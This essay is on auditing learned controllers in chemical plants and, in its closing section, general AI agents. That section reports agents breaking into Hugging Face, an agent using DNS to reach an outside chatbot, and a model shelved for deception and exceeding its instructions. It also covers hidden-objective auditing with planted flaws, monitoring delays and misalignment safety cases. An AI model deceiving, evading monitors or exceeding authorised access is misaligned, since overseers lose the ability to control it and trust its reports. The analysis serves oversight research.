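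The network in the proof may also differ from the one in the plant, and Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Verifiers usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and researchers have found inputs for which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved. Leaving a margin helps, because rounding could easily break a proof that the heater network never exceeds exactly 1 but is very unlikely to break a proof that it never exceeds 1.5. A margin is weaker protection against sabotage, because researchers have also built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on rounding and that ordinary verification can't detect.

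Inputs need translating too. If an on/off valve is recorded as 0 for closed and 1 for open, a verifier given the range 0 to 1 may return a counterexample with the valve at 0.4, a position it can't take. Checking each setting separately avoids this, but ten such valves have 1,024 combinations. The verifier may also have bugs. Some, such as Marabou, can produce a proof that a separate, simpler program checks.

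### Allowing for sensor error

So far the tank controller has always received the true temperature. Suppose instead that its reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees either way. When the tank is at its target, the reading may be 0.1 degrees too low, which makes the controller heat it further. If the error persists, the tank ends up close to 0.1 degrees too hot, but no hotter, because the reading would then no longer show a shortfall. The engineer can therefore prove that the tank never overheats by more than 0.1 degrees, but not that it never overheats at all.

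Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for more realistic systems. They define a safety margin l(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones. For every state on a grid, they calculate the smallest margin the system could reach within a set time if the sensor errors were as harmful as possible:

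V(x) = minimum of l over all permitted errors and all times in the period

States with a positive V are safe. (This V measures the worst outcome and isn't a Lyapunov function.)

The first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula sets the steering. The calculation used about a million grid points and took at most two seconds. It proved the starting state safe for error limits covering up to 99.68% of the errors measured on simulated runway images. At 99.7%, the original controller failed the check, but other settings passed.

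The guarantee therefore does not cover about one image in 300. An isolated large error may do little harm, because the proof assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. Several large errors in a row are more dangerous, and such runs may be more common on a real runway than in a simulator.

The second example is a rover that drives in the dark under a neural controller, with a position estimate that gets worse the longer its lights are off. The team used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the controller's commands at 100 million grid points. This took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the rest of the calculation took about 20 seconds. They also tested the predictive controller that the network had learned to imitate, running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the proof method identified. This is strong evidence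 against relying on random tests alone, since a harmful sequence of errors can be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Allowing for sensor error makes proofs more cautious. The unsafe region was larger for the neural controller than for the predictive controller it imitates, partly because the imitation is imperfect and partly because the bounds are loose. In a simpler version of the rover problem, the region that an older tool called NNV classed as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. In a plant, every safe state that a proof excludes narrows the operating range or causes an unnecessary switch to the fallback controller.

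Grid size also limits the method. The rover's grid had 100 values in each of four dimensions, one of them time. With two more dimensions it would have 10,000 times as many points, and at the same speed the 30-minute step would take about seven months. The method is feasible for a reactor with two or three variables, but not for a whole column unless engineers can reduce it to a much smaller model and bound the error this introduces.

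The permitted error also has to include serious sensor faults. At Texas City, the level transmitter was wrong by about 150 feet. If an engineer allowed for an error that large, no controller that relied only on that transmitter could pass. The failed proof would show that the column needed a second way of measuring the level.

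## Handing over control in stages and monitoring it afterwards

A proof about a controller covers only the plant that its equations describe, so problems they leave out, such as a slow heater or a drifting sensor, may first appear on the real equipment. Plants can limit the damage by handing over control in stages. The controller first runs in a simulator, then advises operators, and finally moves the valves itself. The fullest public account of a staged handover in a chemical plant concerns a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning has run since 2022. Nearly all of that account comes from the plant's owner and from Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the policy.

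### A column that operators still ran by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Using waste heat saves steam, but sudden changes in outside temperature from rain or snow could upset the balance. Earlier attempts to automate the valves with conventional and advanced process control had failed.

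Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, which reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Sakura's team looked for a task with frequent operator actions, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. It did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. This was a sensible place to start because the plant had people who knew how to run the column without the policy. But the results compare the policy only with manual control, so they don't show whether it would improve on a well-tuned predictive controller at another column.

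### Training with FKDPP

The project began in August 2020. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the policy with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) says the simulator was based on design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. The team may have used both. The difference matters because design information leaves out wear and fouling.

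Dynamic policy programming limits how far each round of training can move the policy. In its basic form, the update is

new probability of action a ∝ old probability of a × exp(η · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated long-run reward of the action and η sets the step size. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone, opening it has an estimated reward that is higher by 1, and η is 0.5. The probability of opening the valve then rises from 50% to 62%. An algorithm that always took the better-looking action would jump to 100%, which is risky early in training, when the estimates are poor. The kernel part estimates rewards in a new state from similar states, and the factorial part divides the action into pieces, such as one per valve. With 20 possible moves for each of two valves, the algorithm then scores 40 moves instead of 400 combinations.

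Yokogawa cites two technical papers on this work, from 2018 and 2020, both about a simulated vinyl acetate plant. Between the two, it tested the algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks. Its accounts of the butadiene column don't give the reward formula or the policy's inputs. In Yokogawa (2023), which announced the policy's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara, the institute's researcher on the project, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. Without the formula, outsiders can't check the reward for gaps like the missing low-pressure penalty in the compressed-air study.

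### Engineering review and six months of advice

Engineers first used past operating data to check the policy, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether its control was stable, whether the product met specifications and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team trained it further.

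A poor explanation had a consequence here, which is rare in academic studies of explanation methods. But a review like this favours policies that look reasonable to engineers in the situations they examine. It also didn't remove every surprise. Staff later recalled that the AI used the valves in ways operators had not thought of.

For the next six months, the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. At one recommendation every 15 minutes around the clock, they would have reviewed about 17,500. Sakura credits this long period with reducing risk and helping operators understand and trust the model.

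In advisory mode, operators block bad advice before it takes effect, so the plant never reaches the states that advice would have led to, and the policy never has to recover from them. This makes rejected recommendations the most useful part of the record. If operators had rejected 2%, engineers would have had about 350 cases in which to let the policy carry out the rejected command in the simulator and see what followed. If the rejection rate falls almost to zero, the policy may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. Giving operators a few deliberately bad recommendations during simulator training would help engineers tell which.

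### The 35-day run and the years since

On 17 January 2022, the policy began moving the valves itself. Rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned how to respond to a malfunction. The policy ran continuously for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

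Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators phoned a member of the production team several times during the run to ask if they could stop the AI. There were no takeovers, so it evidently stayed on. An auditor would want a record of what prompted each call, because an experienced operator's wish to intervene is a warning sign even if nothing goes wrong. The absence of takeovers is also weaker evidence if operators felt they needed permission to intervene.

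After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about another year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the technology in March 2023. Control Global reports that it has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

According to the customer story, a new and more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement, however, lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Both can be true if the old version would still have worked and the team replaced it anyway. Staff were also working on a further version, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%.

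The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column uses. Yokogawa doesn't describe any adjustment for weather or feed composition. Weather alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large, but the exact figure is uncertain.

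### What failure-free hours can show

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower.

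| Failure-free running | Hours | Upper bound on failures per hour | Same rate in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 0.0036 | One every 12 days |
| 4 years | 35,000 | 0.00009 | One every 16 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 0.00001 | One every 11 years |

Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a continuously operating safety function to have fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Showing this from operating records alone would take 34 years without a failure, and a single failure would extend that to about 54 years.

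ENEOS Materials doesn't use the policy as a safety function, so the policy doesn't need to meet that target. But the figures still affect the ordinary hazard analysis. The earlier overfilling example assumed 0.1 control failures a year, while four years without a failure only put an upper bound of 0.75 a year on the rate. Using that bound with the same alarm and trip, the estimate becomes 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00075 accidents a year instead of 0.0001.

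Four years is also a generous count, because it includes time when the column was shut down, combines different versions of the model, and assumes that someone noticed and reported every failure. Those years also include few examples of rare operating states, such as startups. If the policy had handled eight startups without trouble, the probability of failure per startup could still be as high as 31%.

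Combining the hours from many plants would be faster, but each plant has its own trained policy, and a flaw in shared software could affect all of them at once. Near misses provide more information per month because they are more frequent than accidents, so a worsening trend shows up sooner. A plant can count how often the limits cut off a command, operators stop the policy, or an interlock acts.

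### Other deployments and their baselines

Yokogawa's next large project was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control a unit that removes acid gases with an amine solvent. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a three-phase introduction in which the agents optimised more of the unit at each phase until they controlled its core process. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The announcement doesn't state the baseline for these figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

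Some companies stop at the advisory stage. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the chemical company Evonik uses models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to recommend efficient operating points, and operators make the final decision. In the first applications, steam use per unit of output fell by about 6%. Evonik forecasts that savings could reach 9–18% in the long term.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, for each of about 100,000 possible settings, neural networks predicted energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The software discarded settings that seemed likely to break a limit, allowing for uncertainty in the predictions,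 and usually chose the remaining one with the best energy score. If no safe action was available, control returned to Trane's rule-based controller.

The two controllers alternated daily. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on each day of the week every fortnight. The team left out the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

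Comparing the two controllers without matching hours by temperature can exaggerate the savings. Suppose the old controller uses 100 kW in cool hours and 200 kW in hot ones, while the new one uses 90 kW and 190 kW. The new controller saves 10% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. But if 80% of its hours are cool and only half of the old controller's are, it averages 110 kW against the old one's 150 kW, an apparent saving of 27%.

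| Deployment | Reported result | Compared with | Allowance for weather and load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | 40% less steam for holding the level | Earlier manual control | None described |
| Aramco gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam, 5% less power | Not stated | None described |
| Evonik columns | 6% less steam per unit of output | Not stated | None described |
| Cooling, two sites | 9% and 13% less energy | Rule-based controller, tuned beforehand | Alternate days, matched hours |

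The cooling trials lasted three months each, in seasons between warm and cool weather. Savings were larger when it was cool and demand was low, so they might be smaller over a full year with a hot summer. Savings also grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues could not tell whether more training data, software fixes or autumn weather caused the increase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

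Even a fair trial shows only how a controller compares with the chosen baseline, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a favourable comparison and leave out an unfavourable one. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that, in simulation, controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. In a real building, over a two-month cooling season, the agent improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

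Many more plants may soon have to make such comparisons. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM, the company's main control system for plants, with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents for a French news site, reports that the FKDPP policy runs as a block inside the field controller that also runs the ordinary loops, that operators monitor it from their usual screens, and that the plant's own staff evaluate the model before it goes into service.

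Both points need attention in an audit. If the policy and its fallback loops run on the same hardware, one fault can disable both. At Yokkaichi, the evaluation took six months of advice within an 18-month project, during which Yokogawa's engineers commented on the plant's data daily. A customer who buys AI control as a standard function may not plan for that much work.

### Detecting drift

The cooling trials show how quickly a plant can diverge from the data used to train its controller. Chillers lost efficiency as dirt and mineral scale built up, then recovered at once after cleaning. Temperature readings drifted and later jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Engineers also changed the software that carried out the agent's commands several times during the trials.

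Luo and colleagues could see the sensor drift because some measurements were redundant. When only one chiller is running, the temperature at its outlet should match the temperature in the shared pipe downstream. A growing gap between the two readings points to a sensor fault, whatever the policy is doing.

Plants can automate such checks with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

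S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 5

Here z is the latest gap between the two sensors, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. In normal running, z averages zero and S keeps falling back towards zero. If the gap shifts by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per reading and sets off the alarm after roughly ten readings. If the readings are independent, false alarms come about once every 930 readings. That would be every three days with five-minute readings, or every two and a half years with daily averages. But daily averages would take about ten days to reveal a shift of one of their own standard deviations, so the choice between the two depends on how much harm the drift could do in that time.

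Monitoring product quality alone can miss drift, because the controller compensates for it. As a heat exchanger gets dirty, a good controller opens the steam valve further, and the product stays within specification until the valve is fully open. Operators therefore need to track the controller's commands too, and compare the plant's response to each command with the simulator's prediction.

A policy can also adapt to a fault in a way that causes trouble once the fault is fixed. The cooling agent learned to compensate for some miscalibrated sensors. This helps until a technician recalibrates them. After that, the compensation may cause errors. Maintenance staff need to know which sensors a policy uses, and someone should watch its commands closely after any work on those sensors.

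### Retraining reopens the audit

Process plants have a formal procedure, called management of change, for reviewing the hazards of a modification before anyone makes it. Retraining a controller should go through this procedure because it can change every weight in the network, even though the network's name and place on the operator's screen stay the same. Proofs and SHAP scores for the old network don't carry over to the new one, and the count of failure-free hours starts again.

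A plant that installs a new version once a year can repeat the review each time. The cooling agent was retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so nobody could have audited each version by hand. The auditor has to examine instead the retraining procedure, the automatic tests that every version must pass, and the limits enforced outside the model.

Luo and colleagues developed a test of this kind after finding that their networks often ignored the controller's settings and predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied in the historical data used to train the networks. Their predictions scored well on the recorded data but were useless for choosing an action. The team exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time, for instance moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree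 Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. The method resembles the input sweep on the compressed-air controller, but the team used it as a pass-or-fail test for each new version.

The team preferred to train on data from days when the agent was in control, because the agent tried a wider range of settings and sometimes experimented on purpose. Few chemical plants would allow much experimentation. If a policy is retrained only on data from its own smooth running, that data may also contain fewer and fewer disturbances, so the training set should keep old fault records or simulated faults.

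A controller's policy can also change without retraining. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) advertises a controller whose reward the operator can adjust even after training. Doubling the weight on energy savings could move the plant closer to its limits within minutes, so plant staff should approve a range of reward settings in advance and test the controller at the extremes of that range.

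Frequent updates aren't always necessary. The 2026 review of building control mentions an agent that saved 5–12% of heating energy across four scenarios, both when engineers froze it after training and when it kept learning. A frozen policy is much easier to audit, which favors it when it performs about as well. A rollback plan is worthwhile in either case. Staff at Yokkaichi were relaxed about their next version because they could return to the current one, but an old version is a safe fallback only if the plant still resembles the one it was trained for.

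### When operators stop practising

The Yokkaichi team describes another fallback, which is to stop the AI and go back to normal operation. For these two valves, that meant an operator adjusting them about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation had failed. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators now rarely use. At 96 adjustments a day, they lose about 35,000 chances to practise in each year of automatic control. ENEOS Materials also lists the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's problems, so some of the people who can run the column by hand will leave.

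There is little evidence on how much skill operators have lost. In Yokogawa's customer story, staff report a lighter workload and say that people can learn new techniques by watching the AI. That may be true, but watching a controller is different from running the column during a storm. Nobody has published a test of whether the operators can still run it themselves in those conditions.

The plant could easily run such a test on its existing simulator, by switching the policy off at a random moment and recording how long each operator takes to steady the level. It could also schedule a day of manual control every month or two, with extra staff present. This would use more steam, but it would give operators real practice and provide an up-to-date baseline for measuring the 40% saving.

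### Missing failures

Detailed accounts of abandoned deployments are much harder to find than announcements of successful ones, because companies, and especially suppliers, have little reason to publish a failed trial. This can make learned controllers look much more successful than they are. Suppose 40 plants try one and half of them succeed. If 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures become public, readers see 16 successes and one failure, a 94% success rate.

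Most projects don't reach a plant. One review cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had reached real buildings. It lists weak security and robustness as obstacles, along with the familiar problems with data and generalisation. For process control, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) adds unresolved questions about stability and the cost of engineering and software development, which some sites can't accommodate. These obstacles explain why projects may never start, but they explain little about why a running controller was switched off.

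Lademann and colleagues found no studies of real industrial energy systems that focused mainly on the difficulties of deployment. Their own trial in Darmstadt is a valuable exception, since they published an unfavourable result. Luo and colleagues are also open about their problems, which included setting some limits so tight that both controllers sometimes broke them.

A buyer can avoid some of this bias by asking a supplier for a list of all its projects instead of a few case studies. The list should show how many reached the advisory stage, how many went on to direct control, how many were still running two years later, and why the others stopped.

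## Auditing practices that carry over to general AI systems

Suppliers of industrial controllers rarely publish their failures, but companies that build language models have started to publish theirs, after several of their agents accessed other organisations' computers without permission in 2026. These agents write code, browse the web and run commands, so nobody can list all their inputs and outputs as an engineer can for a column. Researchers and AI companies have still tried five practices from the plant audit on them, with mixed results. Plants have also begun to use general models, and the older rules apply directly to those.

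### Hazard analysis without pipes

A HAZOP works because a plant divides into sections, each with a written purpose and a few parameters that can be too high or too low. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered using the method for a coding agent inside an AI company but decided against it. HAZOP assumes clearly defined sections and intentions, and it makes no provision for a component that works against the safeguards.

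They relied instead on three related methods. The best known is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control that can happen without any part breaking. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them. They then draw every controller, whether a person, a team or a program, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the feed trip on a distillation column, closing the valve after the liquid has reached the overhead pipe would be an example of wrong timing.

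Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks and found that they described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but nothing this systematic. Mylius applied STPA to a research agent with access to confidential code and concluded that the method finds causes that unstructured reviews may miss. Nobody has tested this by giving the same system to two teams, one with STPA and one without, and comparing the causes they found. The best evidence of a practical benefit is a Google pilot that Mylius cites, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot covered ordinary service reliability, not AI agents.

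Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI company from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They assumed that it already had logging, automated monitoring, human code review and restricted execution. Even so, they found nobody named in the public record as responsible for maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing or restricting the agent. They did find someone who could expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody who could shrink one. Companies may well have filled these posts internally, but an outside auditor still has to ask who holds them, just as a refinery auditor has to know who is allowed to shut down a distillation column.

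STPA also pointed to stop commands that come too late because either the warning or the organisation's decision is slow. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites OpenAI's published account of an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to that account, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came after the review began, so faster detection would have saved 15 minutes at most. How much the delay mattered depends on what the agent could still do during it.

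Another of the three methods, functional resonance analysis, looks for safeguards that weaken through ordinary work. Staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, exceptions to the access rules accumulate, and the same number of reviewers have more code to check every month. Each change may be reasonable, but they all reduce protection. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, one set of policies also governs the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. One mistake in those policies can weaken every layer, as can a fault in the shared level sensor in a layer-of-protection analysis.

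Two more of their findings have close parallels in industrial plants. After a model is upgraded, the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model, much as proofs about a controller no longer apply once it is retrained. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

An AI company that adopts these methods has to repeat the analysis whenever the model changes, and needs operating data to tell whether the safeguards are drifting. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, reviewers' workload, and the number and age of exceptions. They propose that the company publish summaries and give the full figures to a designated auditor in confidence.

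The methods don't supply likelihoods, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave none, so a layer-of-protection analysis can't follow here. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which is false of an agent trying to evade its monitors. In the STPA part of the study, a language model proposed the candidate loss scenarios, so the analysis could have missed scenarios that the model failed to propose.

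### A safety case and its reviewer

A safety case sets out claims and evidence so that a critic can attack a particular step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised in much this way. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. Four of its judgements show how the argument fits together:

| Possibility | Anthropic's judgement |
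|---|---|
| The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| The models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment that appears everywhere | Somewhat likely |

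In an October review for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on evidence that the alignment training or the safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, its monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

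A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model (probability 0.1), enough capability to carry out a harmful plan (0.01) and a failure of the safeguards (0.5). The product is 0.0005. If the next model is much more capable and the probability of sufficient capability rises to 0.5, the product becomes 0.025, which is fifty times higher even though alignment and safeguards haven't changed. By contrast, a high-level trip on a column doesn't get weaker when someone installs a better controller. A safety case that depends on limited capability needs an expiry date, and the next model may arrive before that date.

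The table's claim of "very unlikely" has a related weakness. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, including experience with earlier models and alignment tests on the current ones. Based on each argument alone, it rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. However, if models can recognise when they are being tested, both the tests on current models and the good record of earlier ones become less reliable, so those two arguments are not fully independent.

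The reviewer's independence also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. Still, a reviewer whose client can suppress the result is in a weaker position than a safety regulator, and readers would not learn of a review the client vetoed.

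The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's harsher review of the February edition, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

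These reviews are useful because METR judged separately whether the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is. Plant assessors make the same distinction when they refuse to credit a device that probably works but has not been shown to. The timing needs to change, though, because a plant assessor can approve a design before startup, while an AI company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than one-off reviews when a model is released.

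### Do the borrowed words promise too much?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them.

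In an industrial plant, engineers can back terms like "safety case" and "mitigated" with failure rates and tests of parts such as valves, but no such test supports the judgment that a risk from an AI model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated." A board member or minister who hears that a model has a safety case and an outside audit may assume it has the same level of assurance as a chemical plant, although the auditor has said that the evidence is inadequate.

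Structured safety analysis is useful even when confidence is low. Mylius accepts that AI companies may deploy models without high-assurance safety cases, but argues that systematic analysis would still give them a better-informed view of the risks. METR's October review supports this. Because Anthropic had separated its claims about capability, alignment and safeguards, the reviewers could say which claims they relied on. They would have had much less to dispute if Anthropic had made only a general statement that the model was safe.

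This reply justifies the methods better than the term "safety case". A company can publish numbered claims without using the term, which encourages false confidence unless the reviewer's verdict is as prominent as the company's. Cotra emphasizes making the evidence public so that standards can develop. The examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring are a good argument for doing so, since readers of the public version could not have reached the same judgement.

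### Stopping a release

The control policy for the butadiene column in Japan went through several stages of review before it moved a valve. Stages like these protect a plant only if a bad result in one can keep the next from going ahead. For general models, the clearest public example of a bad result having this effect is OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and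 paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees may use it.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model did not quite meet the standard for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within authorised scope and of reporting its own actions.

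In at least one case, an internal test stopped a major product. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and that news of the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less commercially damaging time.

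It is harder to tell whether the rule would work again. A plant can set its criteria before the trial, such as no product outside specification for 35 days, and anyone can check afterwards whether they were met. Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar is or how far below it the model fell. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible test for regressions, but the predecessor may not be safe enough itself.

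Repeated testing can also let an unsafe model pass by luck. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the company may simply have fixed the faults. But if a company retrains and retests until something passes, and each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The company should therefore keep some tests out of the development loop and disclose how many versions it tried.

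General models also lack a harmless first stage like a simulator disconnected from the plant. Employees give a new model real code and credentials well before customers see it, and the agents that reached Hugging Face were still in an evaluation. A release decision comes too late to prevent harm at these earlier stages, so checks on training and internal use matter more.

### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

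Fung and colleagues could measure how well SHAP traces a fault because they knew which sensor someone had tampered with. Nobody knows the true aims of an ordinary language model, so researchers have to create a model with a known flaw.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever reward models, the networks that score answers during training, rate highly. They wrote synthetic documents describing invented biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained the model to exploit many of these biases. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

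Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from those of skill and luck. Still, it suggests that an outside reviewer who can only chat with a model is at a serious disadvantage.

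Later results are less encouraging. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an automated investigator given a similar task identified the root cause in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in isolation failed to help an investigating agent that had to decide how to use them. This resembles the result from the water plants, where SHAP located isolated changes well but real attacks badly.

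*AuditBench* also shows that planted flaws were easier to find when models learned them from synthetic documents than when they learned them from examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents for part of their training, so the success of three out of four teams may overstate how well auditing works. A flaw that arises by accident, with no documents describing it, could be even harder to find.

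This limitation is less serious in a plant, because a stuck transmitter behaves much the same whether it failed by itself or an experimenter froze it. Auditors of language models need test models with flaws planted in several different ways. They also need some clean models, because a team that reported a hidden objective every time would find all the planted ones without showing that it could tell flawed models from clean ones.

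### Publishing incidents

Process companies in the United States must notify the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours of a chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone. The board, which has no stake in the plant, may then investigate and publish the causes, as it did for the Texas City refinery explosion. The American Petroleum Institute has a four-tier scale for less serious events, from large releases down to demands on safety systems and lapses in operating discipline.

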